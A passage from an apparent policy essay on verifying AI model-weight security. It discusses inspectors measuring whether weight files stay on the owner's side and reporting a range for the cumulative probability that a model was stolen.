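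The objection that an "IAEA for AI" would have nothing physical to measure applies less to weights than to a model's abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But traffic, copies and drives on the owner's side are measurable, and an inspector doesn't have to understand a model to check that its file stayed where it was.

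Baker's argument for strong verification assumes that experts will examine any important system closely enough to notice if it is weak, so false comfort should not last long. That is plausible for governments, which can employ people to read the annexes and check the calculations. It is much less plausible for customers, investors and voters, who would see only the conclusion.

So the statement is worth having between governments or between a company and its regulator, but the public version should probably leave out line 5. Alternatively, each year's statement could report the cumulative probability of theft since the company first trained the model. Inspectors would have to give a range, because nobody knows how often thieves succeed. If they put the yearly chance of theft at between 2% and 20%, and could catch half of all thefts, then after five clean years they would have to report a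 5% to 45% chance of at least one theft.
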